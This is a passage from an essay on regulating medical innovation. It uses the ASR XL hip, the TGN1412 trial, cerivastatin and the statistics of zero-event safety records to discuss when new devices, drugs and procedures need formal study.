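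The new hip also did badly. In September 2008, two months after the clearance, Australia's national joint registry reported that an unusual number of patients needed a second operation. In 2010, the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% needed one within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements combined. DePuy withdrew the ASR XL in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and began a worldwide recall in August 2010. *The 10-year outcomes of the ASR XL Acetabular System* (Jin, Ran and colleagues, 2019) reports that surgeons at one Chinese hospital had replaced 18 of 74 ASR implants (24%) after an average of just over seven years. The group was small, but the result suggests that failures continued after the fifth year.

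The two metal surfaces wore against each other and released tiny particles of cobalt and chromium. *Framing the failure of medical implants*, a study of British press coverage, links the particles to unexplained pain and inflammation around the joint. It dates the first Australian reports of high ASR failure rates to 2007. DePuy had been selling an ASR for hip resurfacing since 2003, so there was a warning about a close relative of the ASR XL a year before the FDA cleared the XL.

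Ardaugh and his coauthors argued that a clinical trial might have revealed the problem, since it showed up in the Australian registry after only nine months. That is plausible for a failure rate four times the normal rate, but a trial of ordinary size could have missed a hip only slightly worse than average.

### The rules today

The central test of substantial equivalence has not changed, but the FDA has tightened some of the rules around it. In 2013, manufacturers could still use the 510(k) process for high-risk device types that predated 1976, unless the agency had specifically required premarket approval for them. The FDA imposed that requirement on metal-on-metal total hips in February 2016, so a new version of the ASR XL would now need clinical evidence.

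In its 2014 guidance, the FDA also rejects what it calls a split predicate, where a company matches its device's intended use to one predicate and its technology to another that has a different use. RAPS reports that the researchers applied the same term to the ASR XL's three borrowed features, but the FDA's definition is narrower. A company may still combine features from several predicates with the same intended use, as long as the result raises no different questions of safety. The FDA's example is a dialysis catheter with one predicate for the part outside the body and another for the tip.

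A bad record does not automatically disqualify a predicate either. The regulation (FindLaw's *FDA action on a premarket notification*, as of January 2025) excludes devices that the FDA took off the market or that a court found adulterated or misbranded. A device its maker recalled voluntarily, as DePuy did, can therefore remain eligible. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices have a recalled predicate.

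In 2018 the FDA considered publicly naming devices that relied on predicates more than ten years old, but it dropped the idea after public comments. *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023), a draft guidance, gives the agency's reasons. An old implant may have decades of safety data, while a recent predicate is often better for software because it is more likely to have modern security features.

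The draft instead advises companies to choose predicates that perform at least as well as expected, were tested by well-established methods, and have no unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. This would bring the 510(k) process closer to measuring distance from validated precedent. However, the advice would not be binding even if finalized, and *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, a list from the FDA's device center, still listed the document as "under construction" and not among those due for completion.

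### Ten small changes

The ASR XL had a poor starting point as well as a long chain, so it does not show what small steps can do by themselves. To isolate their effect, suppose a good trial has validated an operation that causes complications in 10% of patients. Over the next few years, surgeons make ten changes, each of which saves a little time and raises the complication rate by 7% of its current level.

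| Version | Complication rate | Rise since the previous version | Rise since the validated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validated | 10.0% | – | – |
| After 1 change | 10.7% | 7% | 7% |
| After 3 changes | 12.3% | 7% | 23% |
| After 4 changes | 13.1% | 7% | 31% |
| After 7 changes | 16.1% | 7% | 61% |
| After 10 changes | 19.7% | 7% | 97% |

The rate nearly doubles, because 1.07 to the tenth power is 1.97. But no single change looks radical, and surgeons would be very unlikely to notice the effect of any one of them in their own results. A trial with the usual statistical standards would need about 30,000 patients in each group to detect the effect of one change, a rise in the complication rate from 10% to 10.7%. It would need only about 200 in each group to detect the combined effect of all ten, a rise from 10% to 19.7%.

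The example assumes that every change makes outcomes slightly worse. If some changes helped and others harmed, they would partly cancel out. Outcomes are most likely to worsen steadily when surgeons choose changes for a benefit they can see at once, such as speed or lower cost, and each change slightly reduces safety in a way they cannot see. If every change reduced complications by 7% instead, the rate would fall to about 4.8% after ten changes, and each improvement would be just as hard to recognize.

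### Measuring from the last validated version

One remedy is to compare each new version with the last one that passed an adequate study, rather than the last one surgeons used. Suppose a committee requires a new study once the complication rate might have risen by a quarter. The fourth version would reach that limit when compared with the validated operation, even though none of the ten changes would reach it when compared with the previous version. A trial of the fourth version against the validated operation would need about 1,700 patients in each group, which is a lot but possible for a common operation.

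The committee would not know these percentages in advance, so it would have to work from a list of everything that has changed since the last study and ask whether the changes together could plausibly affect patients. Surgeons would need to record their modifications, which they often fail to do. The IDEAL recommendations, under which surgeons report every consecutive case while a technique is still changing, would provide most of the information the committee needs. Developers who rely on old test results for a new but similar AI model have to choose a baseline in the same way.

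The rule would also apply to a series of improvements, and some surgeons would resent having to test an operation they were sure had improved. But they cannot know this from experience if each change is too small to notice, and a study that confirmed the improvement would give other surgeons a reason to adopt the new version.

Drift can also return more subtly, through the studies themselves. Researchers often try to show only that a new version is not much worse than the old one. If each study allows complications to rise by a quarter and each approved version becomes the next baseline, the rate could triple after five studies. The committee can prevent this by comparing each new version with the best validated one, even after later versions have passed.

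If the FDA applied this remedy to devices, manufacturers would have to test far more products, because many predicates have never gone through a study of their own. Some useful devices would reach patients later or not at all. The FDA warned about these consequences in 1986. They are easier to justify for a permanent implant than for a simple tool that a doctor can stop using.

Under the remedy, the ASR XL would have been compared with ordinary hip replacements instead of its metal-on-metal predecessors, because ordinary replacements were the nearest designs with a good record. Many of these pair a metal ball with a plastic socket, so an all-metal joint was an obvious departure, and the first thing to test was how the metal surfaces would wear.

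## A new mechanism of action

An earlier treatment helps predict how a new one will behave only if both work in the same way. Wear in one metal hip is a guide to wear in another because friction grinds down both. Drug developers similarly assume that a compound works in humans as it does in monkeys when they use results from monkeys to work out a human dose. If a drug acts through causal steps that no earlier treatment has used, nobody has checked that assumption, which is the argument for making a new mechanism a trigger for formal study.

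A drug that no human has taken normally goes into a formal trial whatever its mechanism, so in drug regulation a new mechanism affects how cautious the first trial has to be. Europe developed its rules on this in response to a 2006 London trial in which an antibody called TGN1412 put six healthy men in intensive care.

### What the antibody was meant to do

T cells, the white blood cells that organize much of the immune response, normally need two signals before they multiply. One comes through a receptor that recognizes a specific foreign molecule, and the other through a second receptor, CD28. TGN1412 bound to CD28 and activated T cells without the first signal. The German company TeGenero was developing it for leukemia and autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis.

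TGN1412 was meant to treat autoimmune disease by stimulating the immune system. This seemed possible because, in laboratory animals, the drug and its rodent counterparts mainly expanded regulatory T cells, which hold the immune response back. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) calls this selective effect surprising, because most T cells carry CD28, and suggests that the failure to explore it properly may have been the root cause of what went wrong.

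### From monkeys to a human dose

TeGenero calculated its starting dose by a standard method, which the FDA had set out in guidance in July 2005. Developers find the highest dose that does no observable harm in animals, convert it to a human equivalent (usually by body surface area), and divide by a safety factor of at least ten. Sims gives the figures for TGN1412 in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL) and 1st dose*. Monkeys tolerated 50 mg per kilogram of body weight, which converts to 16 mg/kg in humans. A safety factor of ten would have given a starting dose of 1.6 mg/kg, but TeGenero used a factor of 160, which gave 0.1 mg/kg, a five-hundredth of the monkeys' dose.

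That dose would occupy most of the drug's target receptors, although it looks cautious. For a man of 70 kg, the dose is 7 mg. Spread through 2.5 liters of blood plasma, it gives a concentration of 18.7 nanomoles per liter (nM). The share of receptors that an antibody occupies is roughly C / (C + K), where C is its concentration and K is the concentration at which it occupies half of them. For TGN1412, K was 1.88 nM, so the share is 18.7 / 20.6, or about 90%.

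The same formula gives the occupancy at the other doses:

| Basis of the dose | Dose (mg/kg) | CD28 receptors occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Human equivalent of the monkeys' dose | 16 | Over 99% |
| With the usual tenfold margin | 1.6 | 99% |
| With TeGenero's 160-fold margin | 0.1 | 90% |
| Smallest expected effect | 0.001 | Under 10% |

The extra margin added very little protection. Between the second and third rows, the dose falls by a factor of 16, but occupancy falls only from 99% to 90% because the drug had nearly saturated its target at the higher dose. A safety factor protects people only if lowering the dose makes the effect much weaker, which did not happen over this range.

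### Six volunteers

On March 13, 2006, the contract research company Parexel gave TGN1412 to six healthy men aged 19 to 34, and a placebo to two others, at its unit in Northwick Park Hospital. The infusions took a few minutes each and started 10 minutes apart. The first symptoms took about an hour to appear, and by then nearly all the men had received their dose.

The hospital doctors who took over the men's care, Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), report in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* that the men developed headaches, back pain, nausea and fever, and their blood pressure fell. They were having a cytokine storm, a flood of the proteins that immune cells use to signal to each other. The median level of one of these proteins, TNF-alpha, rose from about 3 picograms per milliliter to 1,760 within an hour and to 4,676 within four.

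Twelve hours after the infusion, one man needed a ventilator. Within 16 hours all six were in intensive care with lung injury, failing kidneys and abnormal blood clotting. Four improved markedly after two days, but the other two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days. All six survived. One lost toes and fingers, according to NIBSC's *TGN1412 10 years on* (2016), an account by the British government laboratory that investigated the drug.

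The animal tests mispredicted both the direction and the size of one effect. In animals, TGN1412 temporarily raised the number of lymphocytes, the group of white blood cells that includes T cells. In the six men, the median lymphocyte count fell by 97% within eight hours.

### Why the monkeys stayed well

Regulators found no contamination and no mistakes in how the drug was made or given. The British government appointed an Expert Scientific Group led by the immunologist Gordon Duff. Science|Business' *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe* reported that the group attributed the reaction to the antibody acting on its intended target. *Trial Catastrophe Lends Impetus to Reform* (O'Donnell, 2007) quotes the group's finding that the earlier studies "did not predict a safe dose for use in humans", although they had met the regulations of the time.

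TeGenero had reasons to trust tests of TGN1412 in monkeys. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* compared human CD28 with that of 25 monkeys and found that the outer part of the receptor, where the antibody binds, was identical. TGN1412 also bound equally well to human and monkey T cells. But after binding, the monkey cells did not produce the calcium signal that marks the start of activation.

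Later research found differences further along the causal chain. *Immune‐related adverse events of antibody‐based biological medicines in cancer therapy* explains that human effector memory T cells, which have met a threat before and react quickly, carry a lot of CD28, while the same cells in macaques do not. *Living in LALA land* adds that activation required other molecules to engage the antibody's stem (the Fc region), a step researchers seem to have underestimated. According to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*, working out the science took six years.

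Tests on human cells had missed the danger too. When NIBSC's scientists added TGN1412 to human blood cells in a dish, the cells did not react. The scientists then used a hair dryer to dry the antibody onto a plastic plate, and the cells reacted more strongly than they did to the best stimulant in the laboratory. Monkey cells did not react this way, even to the dried antibody.

Some people had considered a cytokine storm beforehand. The Royal Statistical Society quotes an immunologist's advice to the ethics committee that the risk was low but nobody could completely exclude it. The British regulator's medical assessor did not query the short gaps between infusions and described the balance of benefit and risk as "favourable". A drug that switches on T cells might well make them release cytokines, so the mechanism was rightly a cause for concern, but the animal results were given more weight.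 A reviewer who treated the mechanism as new would have had a reason to trust those results less.

### Starting from the smallest effect

Sims asks why anyone would start with the highest dose they think is safe when they could start with the lowest dose they think is active, known as the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL).

Sims estimates this dose for TGN1412 in two ways. The first uses a published experiment with the mouse antibody from which TeGenero derived TGN1412, which began to affect human T cells at 0.1 micrograms per milliliter. Reaching that concentration in 2.5 liters of plasma takes 0.25 mg, or about 0.003 mg/kg, though nobody knew how the two antibodies compared in strength. The second uses receptor occupancy. Sims suggests that the first dose of a drug that switches a receptor on should occupy less than 10% of the receptors, which for TGN1412 means about 0.001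 mg/kg. She takes this lower figure, which is a hundredth of the dose the men received.

Some later evidence suggests that a dose in this range would have been tolerable. A Russian company renamed the antibody TAB08 and gave it to healthy volunteers, raising the dose from about a thousandth of the London dose to a few percent of it, and none of them had a cytokine storm.

The method has limits, and a new mechanism makes them worse. Sims accepts 90% occupancy for some drugs that block a receptor, so the developer has to know what the drug does to its target before choosing a percentage. The laboratory test also has to reproduce the relevant causal steps. A developer who tested TGN1412 only in ordinary cell cultures would have seen no effect and might have chosen a high dose again. A low first dose only postpones the problem, because the trial must eventually reach active doses. Sims suggests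 using the results from each group of volunteers to set the next dose, and perhaps splitting a dose over three days.

### How regulators use mechanism

The first official response was a rule explicitly triggered by novelty. BioWorld reported that the British regulator, while its investigation continued, required extra expert opinion before the first human trial of any monoclonal antibody, or of any other new molecule that targeted the immune system through a new mechanism.

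The Royal Statistical Society went further, urging regulators to class every "first in class" medicine as high risk and to bar healthy volunteers from all high-risk trials. It reasoned that confidence in applying laboratory results to humans grows as predictions come true, and should fall again when a mechanism is new. The reasoning is sound, but the rule is very broad. Every new class of sleeping pill or painkiller would have to be tested in patients first, even though a patient with mild insomnia is no better able to survive a cytokine storm than a healthy volunteer.

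In March 2007 came a draft for consultation, the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on Requirements for First-in-Man Clinical Trials* (2007), which named three grounds for classing a drug as potentially high-risk:

- **Mode of action.** Developers should consider how new and how well understood the mechanism is, and whether people have already taken drugs with related mechanisms. Possible causes for concern include a mechanism with many different effects in the body, or one that bypasses the body's own controls. The draft gives drugs that activate CD28 as an example of the latter.
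- **Nature of the target.** Caution rises if scientists know little about what the target does, which tissues contain it or what happens after the drug binds.
- **Relevance of animal models.** If the available animals are a poor guide to the drug's effects in humans, the draft says outright that the drug should count as high-risk.

The draft also includes a question about new structures, such as an antibody engineered to bind two targets, even if each parent compound is well established. The Nash case raised the same problem.

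TGN1412 shows why the list should include mechanism separately from animal models. Before the trial, TeGenero could have made a good case that monkeys were relevant, because their CD28 had the same binding site. The draft warns that a similar target does not guarantee a similar effect, but a reviewer would have needed a reason to apply that warning to TGN1412, and the new mechanism was one.

The agency dropped "high-risk" from the title when it adopted the guideline later in 2007. It revised the text after a trial in France in January 2016 left one volunteer dead and five in hospital (RAPS, *EMA to Revise Phase I Trial Guidance, Draft Expected in Late 2016*, 2016). The revised version, the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), took effect in February 2018. The agency's web page, *Strategies to identify and mitigate risks for first-in-human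 and early clinical trials*, still lists this revision as current.

The revision covers all new chemical and biological drugs except advanced therapies such as gene therapy. It has no high-risk category and instead asks the company to state how uncertain it is about each drug. The sources of uncertainty include the three grounds from 2007, a lack of biological markers to track the drug's effects, and any worrying results from earlier safety studies.

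The precautions then depend on the degree of uncertainty. A company may have to characterize the product more fully, or run more laboratory tests, preferably with human cells, to find out whether the animals are a good model. It has to give scientific reasons for the starting dose, each increase and the maximum exposure. It also has to plan the trial more carefully, with precautions between one volunteer and the next and rules for when to stop. The 10-minute gap between volunteers at Northwick Park would be very hard to justify under these requirements.

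This approach avoids arguments about whether a mechanism is new enough to meet a threshold. Its weakness is that the company is the first to assess its own uncertainty, and TeGenero had been confident. Regulators still have to approve the trial, but they had approved TeGenero's.

### Gene transfer and public review

Gene transfer triggered an extra review in the United States. Since the 1980s, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had been reviewing proposals to put genetic material into patients, in addition to the reviews by the FDA and local committees. It discussed some of these proposals in public. The NIH asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, whether the extra review was still worthwhile.

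The institute's 2014 report, *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols*, recommended keeping public review only for exceptional cases. A protocol had to meet two conditions. The first was that other bodies could not review it adequately. The second was that at least one of these applied:

- It used a new vector (the carrier that takes genes into cells), new genetic material or a new delivery method, for the first time in humans and so with unknown risk.
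- Its safety data came from a new laboratory or animal model whose value nobody had confirmed.
- It involved possible toxicities that were not widely known, so that regulators might struggle to assess them.

The NIH director could also send a protocol to public review because of serious social or ethical concerns.

The second item on the list is unusual because it concerns the newness of the test rather than of the treatment. It would not have covered TGN1412, whose developers used familiar animals that turned out to be the wrong ones. The condition about other reviewers is sensible because it reserves the committee's time for cases to which it could add something. It also means that a protocol can become less exceptional without changing, because local reviewers learn more about the field.

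The NIH added a version of these criteria to its rules in 2016, allowing the local bodies overseeing a trial to ask for public review. In 2018 it proposed ending the review of individual protocols, arguing that the field had matured and that the process duplicated the FDA's work. The change took effect in 2019, and the committee became an advisory group on emerging biotechnologies. First trials of new vectors still need the FDA's permission, but they no longer have a special public forum.

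### Familiar mechanisms, unfamiliar harm

Statins lower cholesterol by blocking an enzyme the liver uses to make it. When Bayer began selling cerivastatin in 1997, several other statins were already in wide use with a good safety record. Bayer withdrew the drug in August 2001, after reports linked it to about 50 deaths from rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that can destroy the kidneys. Per prescription, fatal cases were at least ten times as common as with other statins.

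The shared mechanism was enough to predict that cerivastatin could damage muscle, as every statin can, but not how often it would, which depended on the dose and on how quickly the body cleared the drug. Many of the patients who died were also taking gemfibrozil, another drug for blood fats, which blocks the clearance of cerivastatin and can raise its level in the blood several times over.

The drug in the French trial of 2016 is a more extreme case. It blocked an enzyme called FAAH, and other companies had already tested FAAH blockers in people without serious harm. Later laboratory work suggested that this drug also blocked several other enzymes. A drug can therefore have the same intended mechanism as earlier, safe drugs and still cause harm through a different one.

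Many new mechanisms, however, have turned out to be fairly safe. Imatinib, the leukemia drug, was the first successful drug of its kind, and patients tolerated it much better than the older treatment. Statins were also new once. In 1980, Merck stopped its trials of lovastatin, later the first statin on the market, because of reports that a similar Japanese compound had caused tumors in dogs. The company resumed large trials a few years later, and doctors have since prescribed statins to many millions of people. The pause was reasonable on the evidence at the time, but it left some patients with very high cholesterol without an effective drug for longer.

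New mechanisms therefore justify a more careful first study, but not a presumption of danger. A committee would also be wrong to relax because a mechanism is familiar, unless it has checked that the familiar part determines the harm.

### Choosing a level of description

Whether a mechanism is new depends on how much detail the description includes. TGN1412 was both old and new in 2006:

| Description | New in 2006? | What the precedents suggested |
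|---|---|---|
| An antibody used as a drug | No | Risks that doctors could usually manage |
| An antibody that activates T cells | No | A burst of cytokines after the first dose |
| An antibody that activates T cells through CD28 alone | Yes | In animals, mainly more regulatory T cells |

The middle row refers to an antibody against CD3, another T-cell receptor. Doctors had used this antibody since the 1980s to stop patients from rejecting transplanted organs. Suntharalingam and colleagues note that the men's symptoms in the first hours resembled the known reactions to this drug and two other antibodies. The early lung injury that came next was not part of that pattern.

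The middle description was a better guide than the most detailed one. The most detailed description had no human precedent, so TeGenero relied on animal results, which were misleading. The middle description was cruder, but there were human data for it, and those data would have predicted the cytokine storm.

Any drug is new if it is described in enough detail, though almost any drug can also be described generally enough to count as old. A company that wants quick approval can give regulators the general description and then tell investors that the same drug is the first of its kind. London's test counts only differences likely to matter to patients, which rules out trivial detail but doesn't settle which of the remaining descriptions to use.

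The best way to decide whether a mechanism is new is to start from the prediction the developer wants to make. TeGenero predicted that 0.1 mg/kg would be safe in humans because far more was safe in monkeys. That prediction depended on every step from binding to cytokine release being alike in the two species. TeGenero had evidence for the binding but not for the later steps, so for this purpose the mechanism was new. The prediction that cerivastatin would lower cholesterol rested on a well-tested mechanism, blocking the enzyme. The prediction that it would be as safe as other statins also depended on how the body cleared it, particularly alongside other drugs, and the record of other statins was much weaker support for that.

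A committee can ask a developer to list these steps and give the evidence for each. This would have exposed the gap in TeGenero's case, but a list can include only the steps that somebody thinks of. Hardly anyone in 2006 would have listed the antibody's attachment to a surface, and NIBSC's scientists discovered by luck that it mattered.

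## An unknown risk profile

Developers who cannot list every step by which a treatment works usually cannot list every harm it might cause, which leaves its risk profile at least partly unknown. Such a treatment may still be safe, and doctors may know the risks of a dangerous treatment well.

### Danger and uncertainty

When Molly Nash needed a transplant, the odds with an unrelated donor were very poor, but her doctors knew them and could tell her parents. Nobody expected the antibody TGN1412 to seriously harm healthy men, but that expectation was based on tests in monkeys. The antibody's risks were more uncertain, even though the transplant was more dangerous.

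The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. Writers who follow him speak of risk when people can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes and of uncertainty when they cannot. Philosophical Disquisitions' *New Technologies as Social Experiments* (2016) contrasts a new bridge with the first iPhone. Engineers have built many bridges and understand the physics, so regulators can assess another one by estimating its risks. When the iPhone came out in 2007, nobody could have put useful numbers on how smartphones would affect privacy or attention.

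Sometimes doctors know which harm to expect but not how often it will occur, as with cerivastatin, which can damage muscle like every other statin. In other cases they don't foresee the kind of harm. The maker of thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness around 1960, had not tested it for birth defects, and the drug caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies.

This difference affects how researchers can design a study. If they expect muscle damage, they can test patients' blood for it, warn them about the symptoms and decide in advance what rate would stop the trial. If nobody has thought of a harm, they can only start with a small number of people, follow them for a long time and record broad outcomes such as deaths and hospital admissions.

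### Why uncertainty calls for study

If surgeons know from long experience that an operation kills one patient in ten, another study of its death rate would add little. The danger still warrants precautions, such as frank discussion of the risk before patients consent, skilled teams, and restricting the operation to patients without a better option. But if nobody knows whether the rate is one in ten or one in a thousand, a study could change what surgeons do.

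Many authors therefore tie oversight to uncertainty. London argues that the duty to investigate grows with it, and European regulators now ask companies how uncertain they are about a new drug. In *Conceptualising Surgical Innovation*, Birchley, Ives and colleagues (2019) analyzed 72 sources on innovation from surgery and other fields. Some presented innovation as a source of risk, some as a source of benefit, and some expressed doubt that it reliably brought either, but all described its results as unpredictable.

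Danger still matters, because some uncertainty isn't worth resolving. Birchley and colleagues point out that even changing the color of a surgical instrument might lead someone to mistake it for another. The change does add a little uncertainty, but no hospital would run a trial to resolve it. A study is most valuable when the possible outcomes vary widely and the worst would be very harmful.

The American Pediatric Surgical Association's *Innovative Therapy White Paper* (2020) uses the phrase "uncertain/unknown risk profile" differently, for treatments that should help a sick person but could harm a healthy one who gets no physical benefit. Kidney donation by a relative fits this description, yet surgeons have decades of data on the risks to donors. A committee should consider separately who bears a risk and how well that risk is known.

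### No harm so far

Paul Marik's first three sepsis patients did well on his vitamin C mixture, but three good results prove little about its safety.

Suppose a side effect strikes each patient with probability p, independently of the others. One patient escapes it with probability 1 − p, and n patients in a row all escape it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

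p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a treatment harmed 63% of the people who received it, three patients in a row would still escape harm about one time in 20, because 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is about 0.05. Marik's first three cases therefore could not, by themselves, rule out a side effect that affects more than half of patients.

When n is large, the formula is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this shortcut in 1983 as the "rule of three".

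| Patients treated without the harm | 95% upper bound on its rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The 5% is a convention. Bland's *Detecting a single event* uses 2.5%, which raises the bound to 71% for three patients and 1.2% for 300.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons, many of whom were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They collected published series of appendix and gallbladder removals in which no patient had lost a limb or died because the surgeon injured a major blood vessel. The true rate of these outcomes could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on whether the series included about 750 operations or about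 25. They thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to call keyhole surgery the method of choice for appendicitis based on a single series.

The same arithmetic gives the size of study needed to find a harm. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, researchers need about 300 patients if the harm affects one in 100, and about 30,000 if it affects one in 10,000. Small first trials reliably detect only very common harms. TGN1412 injured all six men who received it, so the danger was obvious. If it had injured one person in ten, there would have been about a 53% chance that none of the six was hurt, and the company would then probably have gone on to a higher dose.

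A clean record is also some evidence against harms that nobody has predicted. If 300 patients have had no serious complication of any kind, the 1% bound applies to the combined rate of all serious complications, including unexpected ones, as long as doctors would have noticed them.

### When a clean record misleads

The bound is valid only if the cases are independent, they all carry the same risk, and doctors would have seen the harm by now. These conditions often fail in practice.

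Delayed harms are the most obvious problem. Suppose 300 patients have received a new artificial hip, but only 20 of them have had it for five years. For failures that take five years to develop, n is 20 and the bound is 14%. A bound that high would not rule out a hip as bad as the ASR XL, which had to be replaced within five years in about 13% of patients.

Changing a technique also shrinks the sample. A surgeon who has performed 300 operations but revised the method repeatedly may have done only 30 in the current way, which gives a bound of 9.5%. She can count the earlier cases too if the revisions could not have affected the harm in question, but she may not know whether they could have. The early record can also overstate the risk if it comes from surgeons who were still learning the operation.

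Cases are not independent if they share a cause of harm. If 300 patients received a drug from three production batches, none of them contaminated, the record provides a lot of evidence about the drug but very little about contamination. The sample for contamination is only three batches, so up to 63% of batches could be contaminated.

Early patients may also differ from later ones. Surgeons often begin with people who are likely to recover well, and drug trials often leave out people who take certain other medicines. A cerivastatin trial that excluded patients on gemfibrozil could not have revealed how dangerous the two drugs were together. When doctors try a treatment only on dying patients, they may mistake its side effects for symptoms of the disease.

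Selective publication is harder to detect. Suppose 20 surgeons each perform 30 operations with a true complication rate of 5%. About four of them will have no complications, by luck. If only those four publish, readers will see 120 operations without complications and calculate an upper bound on the complication rate of 2.5%, half the true rate. A registry that records every case would prevent this mistake.

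### Using what is already known

The bound depends only on the number of cases, so it is the same for an untried antibody as for a slightly altered painkiller. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should also use what they know from elsewhere. Bayesian analysts do this with a prior, a distribution that shows how plausible each possible rate was before the new cases came in.

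For example, suppose evidence from similar treatments suggests that about 1% of patients will be harmed, and the analyst gives this evidence the weight of 100 patients. Treating three patients without harm then lowers the estimate only from 1% to 0.97%. An analyst who starts from a "noninformative" prior, meant to represent knowing nothing, gets a much higher estimate that depends on which such prior she picks. Two common choices give 20% and 12.5% after the same three cases.

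Deliberately cautious figures can also mislead when analysts combine them, because, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns, the pessimism compounds. If a treatment has three steps, each with no adverse events in 300 patients, the upper bound on risk for each step is about 1%, and adding the three bounds gives about 3%. But if all three rates were as high as their bounds, the chance of seeing no adverse events in any of the steps would be only one in 8,000.

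Comparing one treatment's upper bound with another's observed rate can also mislead. Suppose an old operation caused complications in 20 of 1,000 patients, or 2%, and a new one has caused none in 100. The rule of three gives the new operation an upper bound of 3%. Someone who compared 3% with 2% would prefer the old operation, although the new one has the better record so far.

These are good reasons not to treat the upper bound as an estimate. But a prior is only as reliable as the evidence behind it, and the hardest cases are those where it is unclear whether the new treatment resembles earlier ones. An analyst who had given the monkey results for TGN1412 the weight of 100 patients would have been confident in a wrong estimate of its risk to humans.

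### The objection from circularity

Some published definitions of surgical innovation include a risk profile that differs from that of standard practice. Birchley and colleagues report the objection that nobody can know an innovation's risks and benefits in advance, and that decades may pass before they are clear. If so, the criterion can't help a committee decide whether to require a study, because the committee has to decide before anyone has the results.

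The objection is sound if the criterion refers to the risks a procedure will turn out to have, but much weaker if it refers to the evidence available now, because a committee can find out how many people have had the procedure, how long doctors have followed them and whether anyone looked for delayed harm. Birchley and colleagues would drop the word "innovation" from regulation and define the activities that need oversight by how much is known beforehand about their safety and efficacy. They would ask how far a procedure's differences from existing ones create new risks, how much can be learned from its tested components, and what new risks might come from combining them.

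Every new procedure involves some ignorance, so the committee still has to decide how much is too much. It should ask for the range of possible outcomes as well as the best guess, preferably from someone other than the inventor. Suppose the old operation has a complication rate of 5%, based on thousands of cases, and experts guess that the new one will also have a rate of 5%, though it could be anywhere from 1% to 20%. The case for a study is strong. One suggestion is to require a study when surgeons expect very different results from the new operation, which they can state in advance, but that test would miss this operation because the expected difference is zero.

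Similar procedures can help to set that range. If ten related operations have all had complication rates between 4% and 6%, a rate of 20% for the new one would be surprising. If their rates have varied from 1% to 20%, the committee has learned that small differences between operations may matter a great deal. This method depends on choosing the right comparisons, as the different descriptions of TGN1412 showed.

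The committee can also ask how bad the worst plausible outcome would be and whether doctors could reverse it. To answer, it needs a credible way for the harm to occur, but not an estimate of its probability. A committee could have used this test to identify the danger of TGN1412, because a cytokine storm was a credible outcome and doctors could not remove the drug once it was in a volunteer's blood. A cream that might cause a rash is less worrying, even if its effects are equally hard to predict, because the patient can stop using it.

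Almost any operation could kill someone, so the worst outcome has to be compared with what would happen otherwise. A risk of death that is unacceptable for a healthy volunteer may be worth taking for a child like Matthew Farrow, who had no reasonable alternative. Meyerson (2013), in *Innovative surgery and the precautionary principle*, points out that how surgeons should approach unknown risks depends partly on value judgments about which risks are acceptable. A common version of the precautionary principle holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. In surgery, refusing a new treatment can itself cause serious and irreversible harm, so the principle does not automatically favor the familiar option.

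None of these replies addresses false confidence, such as TeGenero's confidence in its starting dose or cardiologists' confidence in stents. A committee that shares this confidence will classify the risk profile as known and see no need for a study. It can reduce this danger by asking what the confidence is based on, but some false beliefs will seem well founded until somebody tests them.

### Technologies with little operating experience

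The idea that uncertainty calls for study can also apply beyond medicine. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) defines a technology as experimental if people have too little operational experience with it to readily judge its social benefits and risks from that experience. By this definition, Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in computer, was experimental when it came out, but a new bridge of a known design is not.

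Van de Poel sets no minimum amount of experience, because the amount needed depends on the technology and the effect in question. When he wrote, nuclear power had been in use for more than 50 years, so in some respects it was no longer experimental. But nuclear waste must be stored safely for up to 10,000 years, and 50 years is very little experience of that. The hip implant with five-year data on only 20 patients has the same problem on a smaller scale.

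*Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics* adds that being experimental is a matter of degree, and that even a new bridge may be somewhat experimental. The definition therefore provides a scale but no threshold. It also doesn't account for the stakes. There is no operating experience with a new board game either, but nobody would want the government to monitor it. Philosophical Disquisitions deals with this by treating the potential for significant social change as a separate property, which the iPhone had in addition to its uncertain effects.

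Van de Poel starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what it will do to society. By the time they know, it may be too entrenched to change. Many approaches try to escape the dilemma by predicting the effects better. Van de Poel thinks surprises will remain, so he recommends introducing a technology gradually, watching what happens and adjusting it, as in an experiment.

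Medical experiments require informed consent, but he argues that this requirement does not transfer well. It may be impossible to identify everyone whom a technology could affect, and if each of them had to consent, any one person could veto it. People also cannot receive information about risks that nobody knows. He therefore went back to four general principles of medical ethics. He sorted the articles of three codes for research on human subjects by these principles and then adapted their requirements to technology, which gave 16 conditions:

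| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
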